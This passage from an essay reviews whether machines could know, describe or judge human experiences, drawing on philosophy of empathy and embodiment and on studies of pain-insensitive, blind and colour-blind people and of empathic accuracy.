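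A better test would compare systems that differ only in their access to the world. Researchers could give one model more text and another an equal amount of experience with cameras and a robot arm, then ask both about physical situations that writers seldom describe, such as how a man with a bad hip gets a suitcase up a flight of stairs. The results would support the claim that understanding requires physical experience if the second model kept correctly answering questions that the first got wrong despite its extra text, and would weaken that claim if the first model did equally well.

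### Feeling

Montemayor, Halpern and Fairweather (2021), in *In principle obstacles for empathic AI*, accept that a machine might be quite good at cognitive empathy but argue that it can't have emotional empathy. A good clinician resonates with a patient's changes of mood, which directs the clinician's attention to what matters to that patient, whereas a machine can only apply rules and inferences to the case. They think this difference affects treatment. A patient may mention very anxiously that her headache kept coming back, then wait to see whether the doctor notices before she says more. Patients also follow medical advice more reliably when they trust the doctor, and that trust depends partly on sensing that the doctor is worried too.

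The three deny that their argument depends on whether a machine has subjective feelings. They say that a person giving empathy doesn't need to feel anything in particular, only to have the right motivation and attend to the other person, and that they would raise the same objection to a conscious machine made of chips. This is hard to reconcile with their statements that empathic attention is conscious and rooted in biological experience. If motivation is what matters, their actual objection is that a machine doesn't care what happens to the patient.

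The psychologist Anat Perry puts more weight on feeling. In *AI will never convey the essence of human empathy* (2023), she argued that once people know a machine wrote the words, they can no longer sense that anyone is sharing their pain or joy. She has since told *Nautilus* magazine that a chatbot that claims to share someone's experience is "just faking it". *Considering the Role of Human Empathy in AI-Driven Therapy* (Rubin, Arnon and colleagues, 2024), which Perry co-wrote, adds that empathy takes people time and effort, so they ration it, and receiving it shows that one matters to the giver. A chatbot makes no such effort and would respond as warmly to anybody else.

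Perry and her colleagues asked 1,000 people to share a recent emotional experience, according to Nautilus, and told half of them that ChatGPT would reply and half that a person would. An AI system wrote all the replies, but people felt better after a reply they believed came from a person. BFHU's *Why Human Empathy Still Matters in the Age of AI* (2025) reports the same pattern across nine studies with more than 6,000 participants. In another experiment, 40% of people were willing to wait up to two years for a human reply rather than get a chatbot's at once, while the other 60% preferred the chatbot.

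These results suggest that many people want someone to feel for them, and that they value a good imitation less once they know it is one. The results don't bear on (b), because a description of somebody's feelings is equally correct whoever is named as the sender.

Tagesson and Stenseke (2024), in *Do you feel like (A)I feel?*, reply that recipients' attitudes are a poor measure of empathy, since a parent's empathy has value even if the child doubts it, and attitudes to machines may change. They also imagine a system devoted to one person, which would answer the complaint that a chatbot treats everybody alike, but not the complaint about feeling. They concede that a machine may be unable to share an experience. Other replies change the standard. *Empathy in AI for Health and Care Settings* points out that health care usually defines empathy as understanding a patient's feelings and communicating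 that understanding, which doesn't require the clinician to feel them. *What Is Required for Empathic AI?* (2024) proposes that developers stop looking for true empathy and ask which capacities a particular use calls for. This is sensible advice for building an appointment line, but less helpful to a bereaved person who wants to know whether anyone feels sorry for them.

A person or machine that reads others accurately while feeling little or nothing for them would be useful evidence on (b). Montemayor and colleagues think psychopathic patients are an example, since they can be very good at recognising emotions that don't move them. If so, correct description doesn't need affective empathy. But psychopathic people have feelings of their own to draw on, so their case doesn't show whether something that felt nothing at all could do as well.

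A machine could settle that only if we knew that it felt nothing, and we don't. Scientists have not agreed on what produces feeling in people. In 2025 the Cogitate Consortium, which included supporters of two leading theories of consciousness, published a test of both theories on 256 people in *Nature*, and the results contradicted some of each theory's predictions. A model's reports of feeling are weak evidence, like its claims to know bereavement. Jack Lindsey tried to get round this difficulty in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2025), a study from the AI company Anthropic. He inserted the pattern for a known concept into a model's internal activity and asked whether the model detected anything unusual. The best models identified the concept about a fifth of the time. That is some evidence that models can report on their internal states, but a device can report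 a state without feeling anything, as a fuel gauge does.

Cuffari, Pérez-Verdugo and Barandiaran (2026) say in *Incorporating Machine-Others* that language models have no subjective point of view. In the same year, Anthropic said that its model Claude might have "some kind of consciousness or moral status", as Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic rewrites Claude’s guiding principles*. The disagreement is largely about whether feeling requires a living body or only the right internal organisation, and no experiment has settled that so far.

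### Something to lose

In the 1960s, the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum wrote ELIZA, a program that imitated a psychotherapist by turning people's statements back into questions, and he was disturbed by how readily they confided in it. In *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976), he argued that an intelligence is shaped by the problems its owner has to face. Human beings begin as helpless infants, need food and touch, depend on one another and know they will die. A computer might learn from its own dealings with the world, but these would differ from a human's, so its intelligence would remain alien to human concerns.

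Weizenbaum applied the same reasoning to people, arguing that an American judge, however intelligent and fair, could not sit in a Japanese family court because he had not grown up with the way Japanese families depend on one another. He also quoted a 1923 opinion on Puerto Rican law in which Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes wrote that someone brought up within a legal system learns things from life that no one could get from books by logic and grammar alone.

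This comparison makes Weizenbaum's argument seem less like a prejudice against machines, but it also weakens it, because an American could move to Osaka, raise children there and after twenty years understand its family quarrels rather well. Weizenbaum could reply that she still started with a human childhood, but he would then need to show which lessons of childhood no later learning can replace. His practical conclusion, that computers ought not to make certain decisions even if they could, doesn't depend on their making them badly.

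Cuffari and colleagues give a more recent version of the argument. They belong to the enactive school, which holds that thinking grows out of a living thing's efforts to stay alive. An organism has standards of its own, because some things keep it alive and others kill it. A language model's standard during training is an error measure chosen by engineers, and the system depends on people to keep running. A chatbot can keep the same tone when it hears about the same problem for the eleventh time, whereas a friend gets tired or worried and may look for a tactful way to disagree. *Why care resists coding* makes a related claim about medicine, that care rests on mutual vulnerability, which present systems lack.

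But having something to lose is different from understanding loss. People can comfort the dying without having died themselves, and someone can mourn without being mortal. In the *Iliad*, the immortal sea goddess Thetis grieves for her son Achilles while he is still alive, and readers can follow this easily. Bereavement seems to require attachment to somebody irreplaceable, so a machine that could be harmed but cared for nobody would be no closer to it. Having a stake can also distort judgement. Franka had more to lose than anyone else in the village, which is partly why she hid how ill Klaas was.

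In *Homeostasis and Soft Robotics in the Design of Feeling Machines* (2019), Kingson Man and Antonio Damasio suggest making robots from soft, easily damaged materials full of sensors, so that they have to regulate their own condition to survive. Such a robot would have a basis for treating events as good or bad for itself. Cuffari and colleagues would presumably object that engineers chose the robot's needs. That isn't decisive, since nobody chooses to need food either. A stronger objection is that an organism ceases to exist when it stops maintaining itself, whereas a robot with a flat battery is the same robot once someone recharges it. If the proposal produced feeling, it might also produce suffering. For this reason, the philosopher Thomas Metzinger has called for a moratorium on research that aims at or risks artificial consciousness.

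Researchers could test the requirement by training two agents on the same information and making only one responsible for keeping itself intact. Weizenbaum's view would gain support if that agent were better at predicting what frightened or bereaved people would do. The result would be more convincing if the advantage extended to losses unlike the agent's own, because an agent that has run out of energy might learn only about that kind of loss.

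### A life that cannot be run again

Hasselberger and Lott (2023), in *Where lies the grail?*, offer a reason to think that understanding depends on having a life that lasts for years and changes the person living it. They distinguish completing a task from engaging in an activity, which involves seeing how much it matters compared with everything else one has to do. A woman who takes her grandmother for a walk sees the walk as part of their relationship, and the relationship as part of a life with other demands. AlphaZero, a program that plays chess and Go better than any human, would keep playing even if the building were burning down. On their view, to value something is to grasp its place among other goods in "an unfolding life". They don't say that no machine could ever do this.

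The example is weaker against a language model, which can readily advise people to leave a burning building. People can also weigh goods in a life that isn't their own. A biographer may see what a friendship meant to a man who died before she was born more clearly than he did. A defender of the requirement would probably reply that she first learned to weigh such things in her own life. That is a plausible claim about how people learn, but a machine might learn in another way.

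The numbers inside a language model normally stay fixed while people use it, so without some addition it keeps nothing from one conversation to the next. *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) lists three kinds of addition: further training, longer or compressed contexts, and explicit management of stored memories. With stored memories, an assistant could follow the emigrant father for three years and remind him how much he had disliked his first June in Cape Town. But a record of his life would not give the assistant a life of its own. Further training comes closer, because it changes the system itself and so affects how it responds to things it has no note of.

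Understanding a situation may depend less on remembering one's past than on having had one. In *Theory of Mind Is Independent of Episodic Memory* (2007), Rosenbaum and colleagues tested two people whose brain injuries had badly damaged their memory for events in their own lives. Both people did about as well as healthy people at working out what others thought and felt. This suggests that understanding others does not depend on recalling one's own past. It does not show that a past is unnecessary, because both had lived ordinary lives before their injuries and may have kept what they learned.

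Irreversibility is harder to assess. A system might spend ten simulated years as an emigrant, with new training as it goes, while the engineers keep a copy from the first day but never use it. The unused copy seems unlikely to take away anything the system had learned. If the system knew about the copy, however, it might act like a gambler playing with somebody else's money, and never find out how it would choose if the choice were final. Understanding therefore seems to depend on whether the system treats its choices as final, which brings the argument back to having something to lose.

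An outsider can also know that a choice is irreversible without being bound by it. The social worker knows that the father could not get his old flat back, and she can allow for this in her advice without having lost her own. An experiment could test whether a biography adds anything. One group of systems would be given many separate moments from emigrants' lives, a second would be given the same lives in order, and a third would have to live with the results of its own choices. If the second group did better than the first, and the third did no better than the second, memory would be enough.

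### Which of the claims needs what

Claim (a) requires feeling, more or less by definition, because a system with no experiences can't know how an experience feels from having had it. The feelings must also be sufficiently like ours, as the example of the bat shows. The other requirements aren't strictly necessary. How the feeling came about makes no difference, as with the taste of Vegemite, so if engineers somehow produced grief in a machine, the machine would know how grief feels. It wouldn't need a body unless feeling depends on having one.

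For claim (b) to hold, a machine would need grounding at most. Mary's case suggests that knowing the feeling isn't necessary for a correct description, at least in principle. If text carries enough of what embodied people have learned, a machine wouldn't need a body either. The driverless car's words for traffic lights and ice could be well grounded even if the car felt nothing. Evidence that a robot describes people's situations better after moving around among them would therefore support (b) for machines but would have no bearing on (a).

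The requirements for (c) depend on what counts as good judgement. If advice is good when it turns out well for the person who takes it, a machine needs everything (b) requires, plus knowledge of how similar decisions turned out. If good judgement also means caring about the right things for the right reasons, as Aristotle thought, the machine may also need feeling, a stake in the outcome and a biography.

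### Artificial practical wisdom

Some researchers call the attempt to give machines practical wisdom "artificial phronesis". In *Artificial Phronesis and the Social Robot*, Sullins explains why this looks difficult. People with practical wisdom don't deduce what to do from rules of the form "in situation x, do y", and any important situation comes only once in a lifetime, so information from the past is never entirely enough. A robot with only its program and training data would then lack what it needs to decide what to do. But if situations never repeat, having been through a similar one isn't enough for people either, so something else must explain how some of them act wisely. Sullins suggests that John Dewey's attempt to ground this ability in nature might allow agents other than humans to have it.

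In *Is AI Capable of Aristotelian Full Moral Virtue?*, Groff and Symons (2023) argue that it is not. They grant, for the sake of argument, that a machine without emotions might behave like a well-brought-up adolescent, who wants to do right and usually does so out of habit. But they think it would lack an adult's ability to see when a rule should be broken and which of two values should give way. For example, a wise person choosing between a hurtful truth and a kind lie considers the feelings involved and also what the lie would do to trust among a wider group over the years. Machine learning systems, they argue, can only act on rules or on probabilities drawn from their training examples, and have no non-arbitrary way to weigh competing principles.

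Groff and Symons argue that no program could produce wise action because nobody can state a rule for it. The premise is plausible and close to what Aristotle says, but the conclusion doesn't follow, because neural networks already do many things, such as recognising faces, for which nobody can state the rule. Groff and Symons can reply that practical wisdom is by definition a power that no program can contain, and that a machine that always made the choices a wise person would make still wouldn't be wise. That may be right about virtue, but it wouldn't matter to (c), which concerns only whether the machine judges well.

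Aristotle's insistence on experience can also support the other side. *The Virtuous Machine* (2018) argues that practical wisdom comes from realistic experience and can't be taught, so engineers can't program it in advance and a machine would have to learn it. This leaves open whether reading counts as realistic experience. Aristotle would probably have said it doesn't, given his remark about people who hope to become doctors by studying treatises.

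Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) states a general preference for good values and judgement over strict rules, and calls for the "practical wisdom" to apply those values in real situations. The legal site Lawfare describes this as Aristotle's phronesis. Groff and Symons had in mind chatbots trained to follow a list of rules, such as DeepMind's Sparrow. Anthropic's newer approach at least aims at what they found missing, though the document is not evidence that Anthropic has achieved it.

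The judgment of experienced practitioners is better evidence. In *Can AI Reason Like an Urban Planner?* (2026), expert panellists found that models' answers mentioned the relevant considerations and cited suitable literature but lacked "professional sense", such as the ability to recognise who holds power in a neighbourhood and what will obstruct a plan. That counts against the models they judged. The paper also defines practical wisdom as embodied experience that no amount of text can replace. Finding out whether a later model had improved would require setting that definition aside and asking the panel again.

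## Studies of people who lack an experience

Some people have been blind since birth, and a very few have never been able to feel physical pain. Like the imaginary Mary in her black-and-white room, they lack an experience that other people have, though they have heard others talk about it almost every day of their lives. If (b) is true, hearing about it should not be enough, and they should be bad at describing other people's sight or pain. Most studies that test this are small because the conditions are rare.

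### Pain

People with congenital insensitivity to pain can burn a hand on a stove without feeling pain. In *Is pain the price of empathy?* (2006), the neurologist Nicolas Danziger and his colleagues gave three tasks to some people with the condition and to people who feel pain normally. Participants rated the pain in imaginary situations described in words, judged from people's faces whether they were in pain, and watched video clips of injuries that gave no sign of how the injured person reacted.

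The patients responded to the descriptions and faces much as everybody else did. With the clips, they gave lower pain ratings, differed more among themselves and felt less distress. A likely reason is that descriptions and faces let them rely on other people's reactions to pain. A person who has heard people complain about kidney stones for forty years can rank them above a stubbed toe without having had either. A silent clip of a finger in a car door shows only what happens to the finger, so the viewer has to imagine how much it hurts. Experience therefore affected how the patients judged other people's pain, but mainly when nothing told or showed them how bad it was.

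Patients with more emotional empathy inferred more pain from both faces and clips, whereas in the comparison group empathy and pain ratings were unrelated. Danziger and his colleagues concluded that people don't necessarily need a normal experience of pain to perceive it in others, although without it they may greatly underestimate it unless they are empathic enough to compensate. This counts against the necessity in (b), but the researchers compared the patients with other viewers, not with what the injured people themselves reported. A very empathic patient might also rate everything as painful out of sympathy, which would bring her ratings closer to the other viewers' without making her any better at telling a bad injury from a slight one.

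In 2009, Danziger's team tested whether these patients' brains also respond differently to other people's pain. They scanned 13 patients and 13 other people who were looking at injuries, such as a finger caught in a pair of shears, and at faces in pain. *The empathic powers of those who can't feel pain* (Jarrett, 2009) reports that two regions researchers associate with pain, the insula and the anterior mid-cingulate cortex, became active in both groups. Simulation theorists might expect the groups to differ, since the patients have no pain of their own to use as a model. Danziger told Science News that he had expected a huge difference (*I feel your pain, even though I can't feel mine*).

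Activity in these two regions doesn't show that the patients felt the other person's pain. Ruetgen and colleagues (2015) note in *Placebo analgesia and its opioidergic regulation suggest that empathy for pain is grounded in self pain* that the regions respond to many other things, including anything that stands out. They can even be active in people who feel no pain from what is done to their own bodies. In *Hard to ignore*, Cocks quotes a study in which researchers applied normally painful pressure to two people with the condition and saw ordinary activity in the brain's supposed pain regions.

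The differences between Danziger's groups are more informative. In the comparison group, bodily arousal rose with activity in the two regions, but in the patients it did not. Among the patients only, higher scores on an empathy questionnaire went with more activity in midline brain areas that people use to take another person's perspective. Danziger's team suggested that the patients reached the same judgement differently, by working out what an injury meant emotionally to the injured person, perhaps drawing on grief or rejection they had felt themselves. "It's far from automatic," Danziger told Science News. A correlation among 13 people is weak evidence for this, and the scanner could not measure the amygdala, where Danziger thought some mirroring of pain might still occur.

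Drawing on one's own experience of pain seems to be the usual way to judge other people's pain, though not the only one. Ruetgen and colleagues gave volunteers a fake painkiller, which made them feel less pain and also respond less to someone else's.

Personal experience can also mislead. Lamm, Meltzoff and Decety asked ordinary people to imagine the feelings of patients with a neurological disorder who felt pain from a soft touch but not from an injection. Anyone who relied on their own memories of needles would misjudge what these patients felt. They had to rely instead on what they had been told, as someone who has never felt pain must always do when judging the pain of others.

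### Sight and colour

In 1690, the philosopher John Locke wrote of a blind man who said he finally understood what scarlet was, and that it was like the sound of a trumpet. Locke argued that people who have never seen can learn words for colours without understanding them. *Blind and sighted people understand colour similarly* (Barratt, 2021) describes an experiment in which Judy Kim, Marina Bedny and their colleagues at Johns Hopkins University tested this on 20 people blind from birth and 19 sighted people. They asked what colour an object is, why it is that colour, and how likely two objects of the same kind are to be the same colour (Indiana Public Media, *How Blind and Sighted People Understand Color*, 2022).

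The blind participants were less likely to say that bananas are yellow or stop signs red. But they gave much the same explanations as the sighted participants and drew the same inferences. Both groups thought that two bananas or two stop signs were more likely to be the same colour than two cars, because a banana's colour is natural and a stop sign's colour is part of how it works, while a car can be any colour. The groups also agreed about invented objects, which nobody could have told them about.

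These blind participants understood why things have the colours they do, but knew less well which colours things are. Locke would have expected almost the reverse, because he thought blind people could learn the facts but would lack the understanding. Perhaps sighted people seldom mention that a banana is yellow. Someone who learns only from what others say is likely to miss whatever those people find too obvious to mention.

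Bedny has also studied what blind people know about seeing. In *There's more to "sparkle" than meets the eye* (2019), she and her colleagues asked 25 people blind from birth and 22 sighted people how similar pairs of verbs were in meaning. For verbs of looking, such as "peek", "glance" and "stare", the two groups' answers were indistinguishable. Blind speakers knew that staring lasts longer than glancing and is more intense. In *Thinking about seeing* (2014), Koster-Hale, Bedny and Saxe scanned the brains of blind and sighted people while they listened to stories in which a character learned something by seeing or hearing. In a region that is active when people think about other people's thoughts, the pattern of activity differed between seeing and hearing in both groups. The blind listeners apparently kept track of how someone else knew a thing, even when that person had used a sense they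 had never had.

These results fit Nagel's guess that one could convey the structure of sight to a blind person more easily than its feel. They are evidence against (b) for much of what people say about seeing, but the experiments didn't require anyone to know what yellow looks like.

*Social Understanding beyond the Familiar* (Landmann, Krahmer and Böckler, 2023) tested whether blind and sighted people understand each other's daily lives. The participants were 29 people with severe visual impairments, 14 of them totally blind, and 27 people with normal sight. Each listened to 40 first-person stories, 10 to 15 seconds long, in which amateur actors played either a sighted or a visually impaired narrator. Half the stories were neutral and half were about something bad, such as an illness. After each story, participants rated their own mood and tried to pick the correct one of three statements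 about what had happened or what the narrator thought.

Sad stories lowered listeners' mood by about the same amount whether or not the narrator's sight matched their own. Listeners also didn't reliably answer more questions correctly when it matched. The exception was that visually impaired listeners did clearly worse than sighted ones on neutral stories by sighted narrators. Landmann and colleagues suggest that the sad stories were mostly about things that happen to everybody, such as loss and failure, whereas the neutral ones were about particular jobs, routines and hobbies. If so, an outsider may understand the dramatic parts of someone's life quite well but have trouble following the everyday parts.

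Two features of the design make it hard to say how well the sighted listeners did. First, the researchers wrote new stories for the visually impaired narrators, and everybody found the questions about these easier (81% correct, against 70% for the others), which may have hidden a disadvantage for sighted listeners. Second, although the new stories drew on blind people's accounts and visually impaired people commented on their plausibility, sighted researchers wrote the final versions, so sighted participants were partly being tested on whether they agreed with other sighted people about what a blind person would think.

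### Fluency without practice

If blind people learn about colour from conversation, people should be able to learn about trades and sciences the same way. The sociologist Harry Collins spent years among physicists trying to detect gravitational waves, and by the late 1990s he found that he could argue with them about their work although he had never done any of it. He called this ability interactional expertise, meaning fluency in the language of a practice, gained by talking at length with the people who practise it. Contributory experts can also do the work.

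One of those arguments shows how fluent Collins had become. Barry Barish, who directed a project to build detectors four kilometres long, told him that a 40-metre prototype had already reduced background noise to the required level, so only the extra length was still needed. Collins asked whether the prototype had used "power recycling", a way of getting more light into the instrument, which the large detectors would need. It had not, and Barish agreed that adding it might bring new noise, but only of a kind he thought hard work could resolve. Collins had taken his side of the argument from Bob Spero, a disaffected physicist on the project, but he understood Spero's doubts well enough to press the project's director on them.

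Collins and Evans (2015), in *Expertise Revisited I*, argue that a community's language depends on what its members do and what bodies they have, so creatures that couldn't sit would not talk about chairs. But an individual can learn the language without doing those things. They imagine a lion cub that can learn to talk and grows up among humans. It would come to talk about chairs as its companions do, despite the shape of its legs. From this they derive the strong interactional hypothesis, that someone who has learned entirely by talking could in principle do as well as a practitioner in a test using only language. They present it as a bold conjecture to be tested until it fails.

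To test it, they adapted the imitation game, the parlour game on which Alan Turing based his test for computers. Arsal, Suss and colleagues (2021), in *The Modified Imitation Game*, describe the version that Collins and Evans used. With colour-blind players, it works like this:

1. Three people sit apart and exchange typed messages. The judge and one player see colours normally. The other player is colour-blind and pretends to see them normally.
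2. The judge, who doesn't know which player is which, makes up questions to expose the pretender.
3. Both players answer every question.
4. The judge says who is pretending, how sure she is and why.
5. The researchers then reverse the roles, so that a player with normal colour vision tries to convince a colour-blind judge that he is colour-blind too.

In *Experiments with interactional expertise* (2006), by Collins, Evans and colleagues, colour-blind players pretended to have normal colour vision, and players with normal vision pretended to be colour-blind. Neither group had the experience it claimed, but colour-blind people hear others talk about colour all their lives, while few people with normal vision have heard much about being colour-blind. If listening is what matters, judges should have more trouble identifying the colour-blind pretenders. The paper reports that judges could not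 distinguish players who had long exposure to the other group's language from real members of that group, but could identify players who lacked this exposure.

Collins (2016), in *Studies of Expertise and Experience*, reports that when blind and sighted people played the imitation game, the success rate was 86% for blind people passing as sighted and 13% for sighted people passing as blind, though the number of players was small. Collins and Evans had doubted their hypothesis and chose blindness as a hard case that might refute it. Collins also played the game himself. He and a gravitational-wave physicist each answered seven technical questions, and nine other physicists compared the answers. Seven could not tell who was who, and two took Collins for the physicist. The rules excluded mathematics, however. When Collins later tried to work out some principles of data analysis for himself,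 he got into another heated argument with the physicists and came to see the attempt as futile.

The 86% and 13% are hard to reconcile with (b). Both groups of pretenders lacked the experience they were pretending to have, so its absence can't explain why one group did so much better. Blind people had heard far more from sighted people than sighted people had heard from them. Like servants who had to understand their employers, they also had more reason to pay attention, because they have to get around streets and offices that sighted people designed.

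Arsal and colleagues got a less clear result with a different version of the game. They asked eight blind and eight sighted people to describe aloud how they would cross a busy junction, once as themselves and once pretending to belong to the other group. Another 221 people, including 39 sighted specialists who teach blind people to get around, then judged the transcripts one at a time. The scores below measure how well each group of judges told real accounts from pretended ones. A score of 0 is no better than guessing.

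| Judges | Detecting sighted people who posed as blind | Detecting blind people who posed as sighted |
|---|---|---|
| Blind | 0.94 | 0.24 (not reliably above guessing) |
| Sighted specialists | 0.68 | 0.40 |
| Sighted, little contact with blind people | 0.44 | 0.67 |

As in the earlier games, blind judges easily spotted sighted impostors. But sighted judges also spotted blind impostors more often than expected by chance, which the researchers had not predicted. Blind judges were best at spotting impostors posing as blind, and sighted judges who had little contact with blind people were best at spotting impostors posing as sighted, but the specialists did not follow this pattern. Even after a lifetime of listening, blind people apparently still gave imperfect accounts, which judges could detect without asking questions.

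The transcripts suggest that the sighted pretenders missed practical details. Genuine accounts by blind people averaged 338 words, and the imitations 184. One pretender sensibly described listening for the traffic, waiting for the beeping signal and feeling for the crossing's markings with a cane. A blind person with a guide dog also described standing where the kerb runs straight, so that both face directly across, and using the cars going straight ahead in the nearest lane as a shield against those turning left. Such details have little to do with how blindness feels, and a sighted person could have learned them from a blind person in ten minutes and then repeated them.

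### Treating a condition one has never had

The specialists in Arsal's study had worked with blind people for 13 years on average, yet they were not reliably better than other sighted judges at spotting sighted impostors. A study of physiotherapists gives more reason to think that people learn from this kind of work. Watanabe, Katsuyama and colleagues (2019), in *Effects of pseudoexperience on the understanding of hemiplegic movements in physical therapists*, recruited 19 therapists who had treated patients with hemiplegia (paralysis on one side of the body) for at least five years but had never had it themselves. The researchers compared them with 19 people who had no contact with such patients.

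Everyone watched videos of six stroke patients closing and opening each hand. They then rated what the patient felt on 11 scales, such as whether the hand was heavy or light and whether the movement was irritating. The researchers had based the scales on feelings that all six patients reported in their affected hands. The therapists gave higher ratings on all 11 scales for the affected hands, which the researchers counted as more accurate. They scored no higher than the others on a standard empathy questionnaire, so general sensitivity doesn't seem to explain the difference. Among the people without contact, those who said they often took other people's points of view gave higher ratings on four of the scales. The therapists showed no such relation, perhaps because they already knew what to look for.

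Under this scoring, anyone who ticked the most extreme answer every time would count as having perfect understanding, even a therapist who had only learned from a textbook that such hands feel stiff and heavy. The therapists did not exaggerate everything, though, since they rated the patients' healthy hands much as the others did, except for grip strength. A fairer test would have used each patient's own ratings and checked whether therapists could tell patients whose hands felt very heavy from those whose hands felt only a little heavy. The study also had no group of people with hemiplegia, so it doesn't show whether the therapists understood the condition as well as someone who has it.

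Watanabe and colleagues call what the therapists had "pseudoexperience", and say they can't tell whether it came from watching patients or from handling them. Thamara's colleagues on the psychogeriatric ward had something similar. Pseudoexperience goes beyond testimony, because a therapist who bends a patient's stiff finger feels the resistance in her own hand.

### The experiences these people do have

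None of these experiments tested (a). A blind player can persuade every judge that he sees without knowing what red looks like, as he would probably say himself. Pain is less clear because it is unpleasant and also has a particular quality, such as burning or throbbing. If the patients in Danziger's study did draw on grief or rejection, they may have known something of the unpleasantness without knowing what burning feels like. This would be an incomplete case of the scaffolding that Kind describes.

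These cases come close to providing a counterexample to (b), someone who understands an experience without having had it, at least for pain, colour and much of ordinary life with sight. But they all involve people, who had other experiences to draw on. Danziger's patients could not feel a burn, but they had been frightened, ashamed and bereaved. Blind people hear traffic and feel the kerb underfoot. Most colour-blind people see some colours, and the physiotherapists had two working hands. Each of them lacked one thing in a life otherwise much like other people's, and could use the rest to make sense of what they were told. A language model may have no such experience to use. That people can understand others well without sight, or without pain, doesn't show that anyone could do so without any experience at all.

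In the dispute over Madeleine, the patient who had learned mostly from books that others read to her, Collins sided with Lenat against Dreyfus, agreeing that she didn't need a normal body to become fluent. But he held that computers can't be intelligent because they can't be socialised, that is, brought up into a community's way of talking. In 2016 he still described fluent speech by computers as a distant dream. Computers now speak fluently, which removes the most visible sign that they aren't socialised, though Collins could reply that they acquired their fluency in the wrong way.

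Collins distinguishes interactional expertise from what people learn by reading professional journals on their own. Specialists ignore some published papers that look just like the others, and a reader who never talks to specialists won't know which ones. A language model learns from text, so it is closer to that reader than to Collins among the physicists, although its text includes forums where specialists say exactly which papers they ignore. Collins and Evans also suspect that someone who only talks about a practice would gradually lose the language without regular contact with those who do the work. A model whose parameters stay fixed after training has no such contact unless its developers or users provide it.

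People who lack even more experience would be a closer comparison to a machine, but it is hard to draw conclusions from studying them. Collins and Evans call Sacks's account of Madeleine an unreliable source because he wrote it for another purpose. They also now think their hypothesis needs changing for people born with certain conditions, since these can affect how the brain develops. If someone with very little experience of the world failed to understand others, researchers would not know whether the cause was the missing experience itself or its effect on brain development.

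## Studies of whether having been through something helps

Few people are blind from birth, but adults commonly differ in whether they have had a baby, lost a parent or found out that a partner was cheating. Psychologists can use these differences to test (b) on many more people. They film someone talking about an event in her life, show the film to some observers who have been through something similar and some who haven't, and check which group describes the speaker's thoughts and feelings more accurately.

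### New mothers and the women who watched them

In *Giving Birth to Empathy* (2010), Hodges, Kiel and colleagues showed 60 women videos of 20 others who had just had their first child. Twenty of the viewers had also just had a first child, 20 were pregnant for the first time, and 20 had never been mothers.

Judges scoring empathic accuracy usually give an observer's guess 2 points if its content is essentially the same as the filmed person's own note, 1 if it is somewhat similar and 0 if it is different. If a mother noted that she was afraid of dropping the baby, "she's scared she'll drop him" would earn 2 points, "she's nervous about being a mother" 1, and "she wishes her husband helped more" 0. An observer's empathic accuracy is the share of available points that their guesses earn.

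Women whose experience was closer to the mothers' own expressed more empathic concern, and the mothers felt better understood by them after seeing the observers' responses. But these women were no more accurate at guessing the mothers' thoughts, so accuracy apparently wasn't what made the mothers feel understood. This supports the doubt about the cases of Ratcliffe's in which patients felt understood.

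Women who had never had a child may have done as well because they knew what new mothers are generally like. In *Stereotypes and Empathic Accuracy*, 161 observers guessed the thoughts of new mothers. Guesses that fitted the stereotype of a new mother were more accurate, particularly when the mother's actual thought fitted it too. Anyone who has heard enough about new mothers can guess that one is thinking about sleep, and a language model could make the same guess from what it has read.

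Hodges's study was too small to show that experience makes no difference. A comparison between two groups of 20 is likely to detect only a large difference, of roughly 0.9 standard deviations, so the study could have missed a moderate advantage for the mothers. Israelashvili, Sauter and Fischer (2020), in *Different faces of empathy*, criticised the study for its size and for estimating accuracy without criteria set in advance.

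### Similar experience and lower accuracy

Israelashvili, Sauter and Fischer ran four studies with 803 participants. They expected people with similar experiences to be more accurate about others' emotions. In the last two studies, 77% and 81% of participants also said that people understand others' emotions better if they have had a similar experience.

Observers watched videos of young women talking about something bad that had happened to them, such as signs that a partner was cheating, a parent's illness, or the culture shock of returning home from abroad. In the first study, each video lasted two to three minutes. The observers rated how strongly the speaker felt each of ten emotions, from 0 to 6, and the researchers compared these ratings with the speaker's own. If she gave her anger a 5 and an observer gave it a 3, the observer was 2 points out. In the first study, the average observer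 was about 16 points out of a possible 60 away from the speaker's ratings across the ten emotions. Observers also rated how familiar the experience was to them.

In all four studies, people who reported more similar experience were less accurate. The pooled association was moderate, at −0.37 on a scale where 0 means no relation and −1 a perfect inverse one. The researchers found it again with new videos and with hypotheses and analyses they had registered beforehand.

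The fourth study tested one explanation, that the video upsets people who have been through something similar. It split the total association of −0.32 into three parts:

- −0.19 went through personal distress. Familiar stories left observers more upset, and upset observers were less accurate.
- +0.06 went through empathic concern. Familiar stories also made observers more concerned for the speaker, and concerned observers were slightly more accurate.
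- −0.19 remained unexplained.

Having had the experience seemed to help a little by making observers care, but to do more harm by upsetting them. The researchers suggest that the experience could help people who manage not to relive their own distress.

These figures can't establish cause, because researchers can't randomly assign people to have a cheating partner. The best evidence of a cause comes from the second study, in which half the participants rated how they would feel before rating the speaker. Their ratings of the speaker were off by 19.8 points on average, compared with 18.5 for those who rated the speaker first. The difference is small, but it suggests that thinking about their own feelings can make people worse at judging someone else's.

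The measure of experience was also loose. In the first study, the familiarity question counted things that had happened to someone the observer knew, so a woman whose sister had been cheated on could give a high rating. Rating habits may also have contributed. People who choose high numbers for everything would report more familiarity, more distress and more of every emotion, including guilt that the speaker hardly felt, so they would score as less accurate whatever their past. The result for concern counts somewhat against this, because these people would also have reported more concern, yet concern went with better accuracy.

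Kang, Falk and colleagues provide a further check, with a different scoring method, in *Experience similarity, mindful awareness, and accurate interpersonal understanding*. They showed 77 women aged 18 to 25 a video of a young woman telling an emotional story from her life. The women then watched it again while moving a slider between −5 and 5 to show how the speaker felt. The researchers correlated each listener's ratings, second by second, with the speaker's own. This method does not penalize a listener for setting the slider too high throughout, as long as she moves it up and down with the speaker's feelings. The 31 listeners who said they had had a similar experience were still less accurate than the 41 who had not.

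Listeners also retold the story as if it were their own, and coders checked the retellings against a list of 66 facts. Listeners with similar experience got about three fewer facts right than those without it. This difference is harder to explain as a disagreement about feelings, because the retellings were checked against what the speaker had said.

But the listeners were asked whether they had been through something similar only after they watched the video, so the influence may have run the other way. Someone who remembers only the outline of a story will more easily think it resembles her own, because she has forgotten the details that made it different. The results also come from a single story, and both differences barely reached statistical significance. Together, the two papers make it unlikely that similar experience gives observers of short videos a large advantage. It plausibly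 makes them worse, but this is less certain.

### Reading one's own memory into someone else

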